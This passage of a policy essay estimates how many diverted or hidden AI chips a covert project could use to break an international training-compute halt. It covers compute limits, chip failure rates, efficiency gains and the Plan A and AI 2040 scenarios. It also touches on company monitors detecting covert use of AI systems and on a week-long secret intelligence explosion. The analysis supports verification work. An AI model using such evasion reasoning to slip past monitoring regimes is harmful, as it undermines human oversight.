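in 90 days, and about 1.1 × 10^22 in a year.

The next table applies this to four stocks. A site of 10,000 H100e is about the smallest that Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to find reliably, and 100,000 H100e is the largest hidden site they can't rule out. Epoch AI's median estimate for diverted chips at the end of 2025 is 660,000 H100e. The last stock, a million, is roughly the number of chips that Koopmanschap and Barten think are unaccounted for.

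| Stock (H100e) | FLOP in 90 days | FLOP in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| 100,000 | 2.7 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^27 |
| 660,000 | 1.8 × 10^27 | 7.3 × 10^27 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^28 |

Other reasonable inputs would raise these figures. Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilisation and count 8-bit operations, which H100s perform twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Using both assumptions here would multiply every figure by 2.9.

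The H100e unit will also be less accurate for future chips. H100s and Blackwells run twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, but Nvidia's new Rubin chips run 4.4 times as fast at 8 bits as at 16, according to a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) by Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of commercial models on the forum LessWrong. A stock of Rubins would therefore do less than half as much 16-bit training as its H100e count suggests, though the count would still be accurate for 8-bit training.

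### How many chips a forbidden run takes

The same formula gives the number of chips needed to exceed a limit on training compute. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set limits between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Where the figure comes from | H100e for 90 days | H100e for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | Draft agreement's cap on further training of existing models | 37 | 9 |
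| 10^24 | Draft agreement's ban on new training | 370 | 91 |
| 10^25 | A limit in the middle of the range | 3,700 | 910 |
| 10^26 | Ceiling for most Claude models of 2026 | 37,000 | 9,100 |
| 10^27 | Highest proposed limit | 370,000 | 91,000 |

Looking for suspicious buildings does little to enforce a training limit of 10^24 FLOP, because sites that may be too small to find can exceed it. A site of 1,000 H100e would pass the limit in 33 days while using about a megawatt, and Scher and colleagues say it is unclear whether searchers could find a site that size. The 100 H100e that fit in a shipping container would take eleven months. Enforcement at this level depends on sales records, interviews and whistleblowers.

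The highest limit is much easier to enforce. Breaking it within a year takes 91,000 H100e, close to the size of site that Koopmanschap and Barten think would be difficult to hide.

The cap on further training is the hardest to enforce. Anyone can download a capable open model and train it further, and the draft allows clusters of up to 16 H100s outside declared facilities. By the draft's accounting, such a cluster would reach 10^23 FLOP in about ten weeks, which would break the cap without anyone hiding chips.

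### What recent models took

A limit of 10^24 FLOP might be needlessly strict if dangerous models took a thousand times as much compute, but new figures from Anthropic suggest that strong models take less than outsiders had assumed. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan also wrote that Anthropic's frontier models had mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP and that "in many cases they used considerably less", as backslashN quotes him.

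Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, added that some of the models under 10^26 had advanced the frontier and that people tend to overestimate the company's training compute, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results.

A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes 37,000 H100e for 90 days. The diverted chips that Epoch AI estimates were in China by the end of 2025 could do eighteen such runs in 90 days if they all worked together. A single site of 10,000 H100e could do one run in eleven months. A site of B200s limited to 10 megawatts could hold about 17,500 H100e and finish the run in a little over six months.

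These comparisons probably understate the compute used to train Anthropic's strongest models. Kaplan's statement covers most Claude models, but Nesov notes that Mythos and Fable, the company's largest, could have used more. He uses a figure of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Fable 5.0, which would take 110,000 H100e for 90 days. For a larger model that Anthropic has put off training until January 2027, he guesses 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, or 550,000 H100e for the same period. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic also has three unreleased models, the newest of which scores well above Fable 5.2.

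Some of the smaller models may also owe part of their ability to larger ones. Nesov suspects that one of the Opus models, the tier below Fable, learned partly from the larger Mythos model. If so, a newcomer without access to Mythos would need more compute than Opus did to reach the same level. All of these are one analyst's guesses, and he had to revise his earlier ones when Kaplan's post appeared, lowering his estimate of the compute used to train the Opus 4 models from about 50,000 H100s' worth to 25,000.

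BackslashN calls Kaplan's figure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Nesov answers that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. He thinks Anthropic's newest methods make training about three times as efficient, which would bring a model like Fable 5.0 down to 10^26 FLOP, though a better model would still need more. They disagree about how capable a model must be to be dangerous. If today's models are already too dangerous for a covert project to have, 37,000 H100e is enough, but if the danger begins a few generations later, an evader needs far more compute or must wait for methods to improve.

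Kaplan was responding to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that companies should agree not to pass set levels of loss until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. The advantage of a loss limit over a compute limit is that a developer who finds a more efficient method reaches it with less compute. But it would be little help against covert training, because inspectors can't measure the loss of a model they don't know about and would still have to count chips.

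### Why a real project would get less

The upper bound assumes that one owner holds every chip and uses them all for one training run. Diverted chips in China are spread among universities with a single server, cloud companies, AI developers and probably some very large buyers. A government could order companies on its territory to hand over their chips, but a company evading a halt on its own could not.

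Most of these chips are also in use. Epoch AI estimates that diverted chips supply about a third of China's computing power, so a project that took all of them would remove about a third of the capacity that Chinese AI companies and their customers use. They would notice, and some of them might talk about it, so a government that wanted to keep the project secret would take fewer chips.

Mixing chip types wastes some of their speed. Developers usually divide a training job evenly, so the faster chips wait for the slower ones. Ten H100s and ten B200s add up to 35 H100e, but if each chip does an equal share, the group is only as fast as twenty H100s. Engineers can reduce the loss by giving the types different work, and a project with enough chips could avoid it by grouping the chips by type.

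Older chips are less of a handicap than they might seem. IFP estimated that Chinese companies with access to Nvidia's H200 could build training clusters that match the best American ones at roughly 50% higher cost. The extra cost might matter little to a covert project that already has the chips.

The links between chips are a more serious limit. Chips exchange results constantly during training, and connections between buildings are far slower than those within one. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the largest successful decentralised run so far reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model. If frontier scale means 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, that run used 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP, which is at or just below the level the draft agreement bans.

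A record set in the open by groups with few chips is weak evidence of what a determined government could do, but it does make it unsafe to treat a million scattered chips as one big computer. MIRI estimates that a limit on memory nearly doubles the cost of spreading a forbidden run over small clusters, which implies that such runs are expensive but possible. Ordinary devices would not be an easy substitute. Astral Codex Ten cites an estimate from Plan A that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of all the world's phones and computers.

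Power limits how many chips a project can put in one place. Epoch AI's 660,000 H100e are about 466,000 physical chips, which would need around 580 megawatts at 1.25 kilowatts each. A government acting openly could easily supply that much. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* considers expanding planned American sites to 7.4 gigawatts, more than twelve times as much, and concludes that power would hold back a national project less than the supply of chips. Power would limit a covert project more than chips would, because the project already has the chips and every large power supply makes it easier to find.

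### The cost of experiments

A developer does not know in advance which design, data and settings will work, so it trains many smaller models before the large one. Published compute totals for a finished model do not include these smaller runs.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of what an AI company might disclose about its chips. In the example, 64% are used for research on more capable models, 19% serve customers, and the rest are used for safety work or stand idle. At these illustrative percentages, a company with a million H100e would use roughly 7 × 10^27 FLOP for research on more capable models in a year, or seventy times a final training run of 10^26 FLOP. That research would benefit several models, so the ratio for each would be lower.

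Better numbers may become available. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to publish three measures, including compute allocation, and says independent evaluators will monitor them.

An evader's goal determines how much of this work it could skip. To reproduce a 2026 model from published methods, a competent team might need little more than the final run and some tests. To go beyond published methods, it would have to do the experiments itself, with far fewer chips than a leading company has.

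Small experiments can also mislead. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help little, or even hurt, in small runs and become valuable only in large ones. In his made-up example, one technique multiplies efficiency by 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and by four at 10^25. A project that tested it only at the smaller scale would probably discard it.

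A test using 10^25 FLOP would occupy a site of 10,000 H100e for 33 days, so the site could run eleven a year if it did nothing else. With 100,000 H100e, the project could run 110. Davidson, who examines whether AI could rapidly improve its own software without more chips, thinks the need for large tests has only a small effect on AI companies, which he guesses measure their progress at large scale every few months. Smaller projects could run such tests less often.

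No source reliably estimates any of these discounts, so the next table uses harsh guesses to show how much they could matter. It starts with the 660,000 H100e running for a year and applies the guesses cumulatively.

| Assumption | FLOP left for the final run |
|---|---|
| Every chip works on one run | 7.3 × 10^27 |
| The project obtains only a fifth of the chips | 1.5 × 10^27 |
| It spends nine-tenths of its computing on experiments | 1.5 × 10^26 |
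| Mixed chips and slow links waste half of the rest | 7.3 × 10^25 |

The discounts cut the total by a factor of a hundred. The final run would then be far below the highest proposed limit and a little below the 10^26 that Kaplan gives for most Claude models, but still 73 times the threshold for the draft agreement's ban. The practical difficulties of a covert project might therefore do much to keep training within the limits of a loose halt, but they would make almost no difference under a strict one.

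### The covert project in *AI 2040*

Training one strong model is a modest goal for a covert project. "Covert AI Projects", the AI Futures Project's supplement to *AI 2040*, estimates how long a hidden programme would take to reach an intelligence explosion.

In early 2029, when the deal begins, the scenario's Chinese project has about 500,000 H100e out of 200 million worldwide, half of which do AI research. By the formula, it could do 5.5 × 10^27 FLOP a year, enough for 55 training runs of 10^26 FLOP. It could therefore easily match most of this year's Claude models. In the scenario, the project is still expected to be slow because it has to invent the AI of the 2030s.

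The size of a covert project depends on how many chips a government can hide. The group thinks inspectors would find 98.5% of the world's chips, leaving 3 million H100e. But many of those would be lost, broken or scattered among owners with no link to a secret programme. *Five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, a post by one of the plan's co-authors, gives the supplement's median estimate that a competent Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's computing power.

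Half a per cent of 200 million H100e is 1 million, twice the size of the project in the scenario. The figures match if the 0.5% refers to the 100 million used for research, or to the stock a year or so before the deal, when a government would have had to start setting chips aside. Otherwise, the scenario's project is half the size of the group's own median.

Diverted chips alone may already exceed both numbers, since estimates for late 2026 run from 1.1 million to 2 million H100e. The scenario's figure therefore holds only if inspectors find most of these chips, China declares them, or their owners keep them for ordinary business. Any of these could happen, but finding the chips is difficult for American inspectors, and the other two depend on the government that the scenario assumes is cheating.

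The group's ratio of one to 200 compares the project with all the world's AI research. The project has about one-thirtieth of the computing that the leading companies had before the deal, according to a team member's comment on *introduction for and reactions to plan a*, a survey of the plan's critics. This second comparison is the better guide to what the project could do alone, because no single company controls all the world's research.

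Progress does not slow in proportion to computing power. Larsen and Dean, who co-wrote the plan, estimate that capping research on capabilities at 15% of each company's chips from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. That cap is a cut of more than three-quarters from the 64% in their example. The covert project faces a much deeper cut and can't add chips as the capped companies could. Astral Codex Ten reports the resulting estimate as "somewhere north of a decade".

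The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, allows a rough check on the estimate of a decade. A reader commenting on *introduction for and reactions to plan a* pointed out that the scenario's fictional company used 4 × 10^28 FLOP, at 30% utilisation, to reach its most advanced AI. At the same utilisation, 500,000 H100e would need about eight and a half years to do that much computation. This suggests that the estimate is roughly consistent with the group's other assumptions, but it is not independent evidence, because the same group produced both scenarios.

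### How much the project could copy

A covert project could use some of the progress made by legal companies. The *five counterintuitive insights* post estimates how much of that progress would leak to it under three rules on secrecy. Under total research transparency, which *AI 2040* recommends, companies publish their training code and algorithms but protect the finished models. Under filtered transparency, selected auditors and researchers work in long-term isolation and pass on only what matters for safety. Under algorithmic security, almost nothing gets out.

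| Rule | Algorithms and data leaked | Finished models leaked | Total progress a covert project could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 10% | 38% |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 1% | 24% |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 0.1% | 7% |

The post labels the first column as the share "defended", but its totals are correct only if the column shows the share that leaks. The post assumes that half of all progress comes from algorithms and data and half from training compute. A stolen model gives the thief the benefit of the compute used to train it. For the first row, the total is half of 67% plus half of 10%, or about 38%.

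Under the group's preferred rule, a covert project gets more than a third of the legal companies' progress, over five times as much as under the strictest rule. The group accepts this because openness helps regulators and outside researchers, and because they expect safety rules to slow the discovery of new algorithms. The estimates for each row are judgements, and the post gives no way to test them.

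AI workers are harder to copy. In the scenario, the legal companies deploy AI systems as good as top human experts, which could greatly speed up a covert project's research. The team member expects it would be very hard for the project to use those systems for research undetected, because the companies' monitors would see the requests. The project could run a stolen or home-made system on its own chips, but that would leave fewer chips for experiments.

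### The odds, and the critics

The same team member puts the chance that a covert project secretly reaches TED-AI before 2040 at about 10%. TED-AI is the group's name for AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly every mental task. The *five counterintuitive insights* post gives about 20% for a different event, in which a covert project, possibly one that inspectors discover too late, overtakes the deal's members in the first ten years or comes close enough to force them to act. Both colleagues think the deal is more likely to break down or badly weaken for other reasons, at about 50%.

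The post adds that it is possible neither country will attempt a large covert project. If its 20% estimate accounts for that possibility, the danger from a project that someone did attempt must be higher than 20%. An official deciding how much to spend on inspections would want that higher figure, which the group has not published in these posts.

Kaplan's figures appeared five months after the plan, so the plan's estimates do not reflect them. BackslashN argues that the plan could safely publish algorithms only because monitors would cover every cluster large enough to use them, and that clusters too small to be monitored may already be able to use them. Another commenter in the same discussion concludes that covert projects are easier than the plan assumed, because frontier models need less compute than people thought and better algorithms seem easier to find. In the commenter's view, the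 slowdown therefore can't last as long.

The second reason is more damaging to the plan. If algorithms improve quickly even when chips are scarce, a ratio of one to 30 or one to 200 is a weaker guide to how far behind the project would be. A final run that needs less computing would not help much, because the scenario's project spends most of its computing on experiments and already has enough for many final runs. Kaplan still ranks compute among the most important resources for AI research.

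Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes a danger that an estimate of hidden chips leaves out. By the 2030s, under Plan A, many companies and countries would have enough computing power and good enough software to start a very fast intelligence explosion. If just one of them did so in secret, it could have superintelligence within a week. Such a project would use declared chips taken out of the monitors' control, so finding every hidden chip would not prevent it. Plan A would address this by placing each side's data centres where the other could quickly force their destruction.

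The reader who cited the *AI 2027* figure also asked about a sudden breakthrough, such as a design modelled on the brain. Someone replied in the same discussion that people have long tried to find one without success, and that the plan gives them no obvious new advantage. That argument is fair about the past but weaker for a decade in which AI systems do much of the searching, though the plan would restrict that kind of research at monitored sites.

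The AI Futures Project's *additional research for plan a* says that many members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects while writing, and that further effort could improve the estimates significantly. Publishing results for projects of one million and two million H100e would be a useful start, since the evidence on diverted chips already allows for both.

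## How a long halt changes the value of the stock

A hidden chip won't stay equally useful over a halt of several years, because chips break and can't be replaced, while better training methods let the surviving ones do more. The calculations so far leave out both effects.

### How fast chips fail

Most of the evidence comes from operators of large clusters, who log every fault. Meta recorded 268 GPU-related failures in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. Epoch AI converts this to one failure per chip every nine years, or about 11% a year. SpaceDaily takes a figure of 9% a year from a Meta study of Llama, probably based on a narrower count of the same faults.

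In these records, a failure is an event that stopped the job, and the chip often survives it. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from such failures, separates faults that a restart fixes from faults that require a reset, repair or replacement. It cites a study of 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, in which a restart on the same hardware fixed 22.7% of failures, and a study of 256 GPUs, in which it fixed 73%. If those shares applied to Llama 3, between 3% and 9% of the chips would have needed more than a restart each year.

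Results from a later Meta job are similar. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a run on about 32,000 GPUs that stopped 2.3 times a day for every 1,000 servers. At eight chips per server, that is about one interruption a year for every ten chips. GPU faults, mostly in memory, caused roughly a third of the interruptions, a rate of a little over 3% per chip per year. Most of the others came from storage drives, software, cables and maintenance.

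According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM reported much worse hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, and many of the faults required repair by the vendor. Without repairs, 22–46% of the hardware would have been out of action after a year. The rate is probably for whole servers, which have many more parts that can fail than a single chip.

Chips also seem to fail more often when they are worked harder. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) compares two Meta clusters with 24,000 A100s between them. One had 6.5 failures per 1,000 server-days and the other 2.3, and staff replaced GPUs about three times as often in the first. The paper suggests that heavier workloads explain the difference. A covert project would want to run its chips as hard as possible, so its failure rate may be closer to that of the first cluster.

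Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019, provides data over a longer period. In the cleaned data that *SSH-Net* (2026) analyses, only 4,220 of 19,319 GPUs (22%) ever had either of the two main kinds of failure. Epoch AI cites an average of 2.9 years between failures for each Titan GPU, which suggests that most would have failed within six years, but that average presumably includes repeat faults or more kinds of fault.

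Cooling made a large difference to how long GPUs lasted on Titan. Goedecke reports in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* that more than 95% of the GPUs in the coolest part of each cabinet survived for three years. After six years, survival ranged from over 90% in the best positions to just over 60% in the worst. An evader who uses less cooling equipment to make a building look ordinary could therefore lose more chips.

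### Broken chips and unprofitable ones

Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* gives a much shorter useful life of one to three years, based partly on a remark by an unnamed Google architect. Goedecke traces that remark to an anonymous investor's social media account, which appears to have taken it from a paid interview. As counterevidence, he cites Google's statement that it has eight-year-old TPUs running at full utilization, and a February 2026 statement by the head of Amazon's cloud business that the company had never retired an A100 server. According to Shilov of Tom's Hardware, the architect advised using chips less to make them last longer.

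Much of the disagreement is about money. A chip can work perfectly and still be worth replacing, because a newer one does several times as much work with the same electricity. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DumpsterCluster*, found that the price of a V100 had fallen from $10,000 at launch in 2018 to $60 in March 2026, and that of an A100 from $12,000 to $1,900. They bought 128 used V100s and ran language models on them for a year. The hardware was cheap and fast enough to be useful, but it saved money only where electricity was inexpensive.

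A halt would remove most of the reasons for replacing working chips. An evader who can't buy newer chips has reason to keep using the old ones until they fail. Financial estimates of chip lifetime, including the four to six years that Nvidia defends, are therefore a poor guide to how long a hidden stock would last.

The timing of chip failures matters as much as their rate. Epoch AI puts a typical chip's life at three to six years. To estimate Nvidia's total stock, it assumes that lifetimes follow a bell curve with an average of five years and a standard deviation of 1.5 years. The next table compares this assumption with constant yearly failure rates.

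| Assumption | Working after 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% fail each year | 91% | 86% | 74% |
| 10% fail each year | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 20% fail each year | 51% | 33% | 11% |
| Epoch AI's bell curve, for new chips | 91% | 50% | almost none |

For the first three years, the bell curve looks like a failure rate of 3%. After ten years it leaves no working chips, while a constant rate of 10% still leaves a third of them. The critic of Plan A who expected most hidden chips to break within about five years roughly shared Epoch's assumption. Titan's record suggests that this assumption is too pessimistic for well-cooled chips, but nobody has run a large cluster of H100s for ten years. Chips in a hidden stock would also be a few years old when the halt began, so any wearing out would come sooner than the table suggests.

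### Running a cluster without its maker

A covert project could not return a broken GPU for a replacement, as a legitimate owner can, so it would have to take parts from its own machines. Suppose it has 100 eight-chip servers and 10% of the chips fail at random in a year. The chance that all eight chips in a server still work is 0.9^8, or 43%, so about 57 servers would have at least one dead chip. If technicians can move working chips between servers, they can fill 90 servers and use the other ten for spare parts. The project's losses therefore depend heavily on whether it has people who can do that work.

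A covert project would also need spare chips to cover temporary faults. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) studied 1,168 GPUs at the University of Illinois over two and a half years in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*. Resets and reboots cleared most of the serious errors, although one incident took a server out of use for 23 hours. They estimate that a large job would need 5–20% more hardware than it uses at any one time. Cao and colleagues kept 10% extra and tested every used chip before installing it.

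The maker's help is harder to replace when a fault is in the software. Kokolis and colleagues describe a wave of GPU failures that continued until they installed a new driver, the program that controls the chip. Salpekar and colleagues lost servers to a bug in the built-in software of their storage drives. Publicly available updates would solve some of these problems, but an evader who found a new bug could not send Nvidia the logs. Ordinary parts such as drives and cables would be easier to get, since a halt on AI chips wouldn't restrict them.

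Large clusters also lose more time to faults. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes and take ten minutes to restart, leaving 44% of the time for training. Their software raises this to 80% by letting most of the cluster continue while the failed part recovers. Without similar software, a covert project on that scale would lose more of its capacity to restarts than to several years of chip failures.

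### What gains in training efficiency measure

According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Ho and colleagues' 2024 analysis of 231 language models found that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). That is a 2.7-fold efficiency gain each year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.4. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives "roughly 2–6x", but this figure comes from a 2024 study and looks like the same interval, so it adds little confidence.

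*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) gives a higher estimate, with the training compute needed to reach a given level of estimated capability falling about sixfold a year. Ho and colleagues also looked for models that matched earlier ones with less compute, and found yearly reductions from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold. They call this second method unreliable because they had few models to compare. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose control of AI, collects estimates from threefold to 60-fold a year.

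The price of using a model of fixed ability has fallen even faster, by a factor of between nine and 900 a year, but this is the wrong measure of how a hidden stock's value changes. Part of the fall comes from better chips and lower profit margins, which don't help an evader who already owns the chips. The evader also gains nothing from the yearly improvement of about 1.3 times in the computation a dollar buys, which Scher and Thiergart count alongside gains in efficiency.

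*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested important advances by removing them from models one at a time and by comparing how different designs improve with scale. Most of the gains depended on having more compute, and only a minor share came from advances that worked equally well at any scale. If this is right, a project with a fixed and shrinking stock of chips would get less out of new methods than the headline figures imply.

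But a project that only wanted to reproduce an existing model might get more from the stock. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, notes that research may reduce the compute needed for abilities that AI already has faster than it creates new ones. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) offers some support. In its sample, methods shared across the industry improved efficiency 7.5-fold, while the compute needed to reach modest levels of ability fell by a factor of up to 8,000. Developers' private methods and differences between individual models explain much of the gap.

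An evader could make one large gain by stealing another developer's private methods. Developers differ by a factor of up to 61 in the compute they need to reach the same ability, so a weak developer with a strong one's methods might improve greatly without any new research. If 10% of its chips failed each year, the losses would take about fifteen years to cancel out even a fivefold gain.

### How much of the pace would survive a halt

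The historical rates come from a period when companies increased their spending on research and computing every year. A halt would end that growth, and an agreement of the kind Scher and colleagues propose would also ban much of the research. Scher, one of that agreement's drafters, guesses in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) that the ban would cut frontier research effort to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

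Some of the remaining research would need very few chips. Scher cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from work that used fewer than eight H100e, too few for anyone to detect reliably. Researchers would still have to test such ideas at scale, and it is not publicly known how much a shortage of compute would slow them.

The AI Futures Project gives the most specific estimate in its suggestions for further work on *Plan A*. It estimates that a tenfold cut in research compute would make an intelligence explosion about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. If efficiency gains slowed by the same factor, a threefold yearly gain would shrink to the sixth root of three, or about 1.2 times a year, with a range of 1.15 to 1.37. The sixfold rate would shrink to about 1.35, with a range of 1.25 to 1.67. This is a rough use of the estimate,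 which concerns research done largely by AI systems and doesn't account for a legal ban.

Automation could push the pace back up. Scher and Thiergart expect improving training methods to be among the easier kinds of research to automate. Scher argues that once AI systems can do this work, a covert project could rely on chips alone, without rare human experts. The yearly gain would then depend partly on the size of the hidden stock.

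Software can also make old chips faster without changing the training method. Fortune (2025) reports analysts' estimate that software improvements have made the five-year-old A100 two to three times as fast as it was at first. Spread evenly over five years, that is a gain of 15–25% a year, enough to offset an annual failure rate of 13–20%. Nvidia presumably did most of this work, so an evader could count on less of it during a halt.

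### Whether to restrict the research itself

The AI Futures Project wants efficiency to improve slowly but also wants the research to be public. In the online debate after it announced the plan, one critic called for almost the opposite. Only researchers with security clearances would work on advanced methods, American and Chinese officials would sit in each other's laboratories, and publishing a discovery would be a serious crime. The critic mainly cites history, including Google's decision to give away the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and thinks most technical progress over the past 200 years has depended on sharing ideas in this way.

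One of the plan's co-authors replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks and companies' safety claims, in addition to the usual harms of restricting speech. Another participant raised a problem relevant to hidden chips. If officials from both governments were in every laboratory, both governments would learn of any extremely efficient method, and each could run it without the other knowing. The critic accepted that this would still be very dangerous but thought the delay was worth having. The co-author was open to a stricter version if it had enough political support.

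The two sides are partly worried about different cheats. The critic fears a discovery that anybody could use, and secrecy would help against that. The reply is about two governments that already have chips and would know the secrets.

Other participants would leave research mostly alone and cut the supply of chips instead. One thought that this could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios, because research slows when compute is scarce. *Plan A* acknowledges, in its suggestions for further work, that such a version would be easier to enforce. But if the legal stock stayed small, a covert project's hidden chips would make up a larger share of the world's computing power than the one part in 200 that *Plan A* assumes, and the project could use every published improvement.

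Scher lists 28 measures governments could use to check that a ban on research was working. Some apply to known AI companies, such as software that reviews their code and auditors who work on their premises. Inspectors could also check training runs at declared sites for unfamiliar methods, which would stop an evader from developing a method in secret and then using it on a large monitored cluster. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective against secret projects. He suggests offering whistleblowers asylum for their families and rewards modelled on those of the US financial regulator, which has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010.

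The hardest case Scher describes is a data centre that inspectors don't know about, where an evader could both test new methods and use them. Inspectors can fully enforce a ban on research only where they have already found the chips.

### Combining wear and better methods

A simple formula combines the two effects:

effective stock = starting stock × (1 − failure rate)^years × (yearly gain)^years

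The result is the number of chips that, with the methods available at the start of the halt, could do what the surviving chips can do now. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also describes efficiency gains as if the hardware fleet had grown. The stock holds its value if the yearly efficiency gain equals 1 ÷ (1 − yearly failure rate), which is 1.03 for a failure rate of 3%, 1.11 for 10% and 1.25 for 20%.

The next table starts with Epoch AI's median of 660,000 diverted H100e and runs for three years. The failure rates and gains are illustrative.

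| Failure rate | No gain | Gain of 1.2 a year | Gain of 2 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 480,000 | 830,000 | 3.8 million |
| 20% a year | 340,000 | 580,000 | 2.7 million |

Doubling the failure rate cuts the result by about 30%, while raising the yearly gain from 1.2 to 2 multiplies it by more than four. At the measured failure rates, which are mostly below 20%, almost any continuing research would at least preserve the value of the stock. In the table, the stock clearly loses value only if the halt freezes methods completely.

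The formula assumes that a better method helps equally at every scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same assumption and warns that it may not hold. If most gains need growing amounts of compute, the right-hand column is too high. The formula also assumes that the evader gets every improvement as soon as somebody makes it, and it doesn't subtract the chips the project would use for its own research.

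Better methods also shrink the site that an evader needs, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out. A 90-day run at Kaplan's ceiling takes 37,000 H100e. If methods became twice as efficient each year, the same run would take about 4,600 after three years, few enough for outside searchers to miss. With a 1.2-fold gain each year, it would still take about 21,000.

Chip failures would do little to stop a covert project from reproducing a 2026 model. A project that started with 660,000 H100e and lost 10% of its remaining chips each year would still have 230,000 after a decade, many times what it would need. Failures would hurt a project much more if it were trying to improve on published methods, because it would need most of its chips for experiments.
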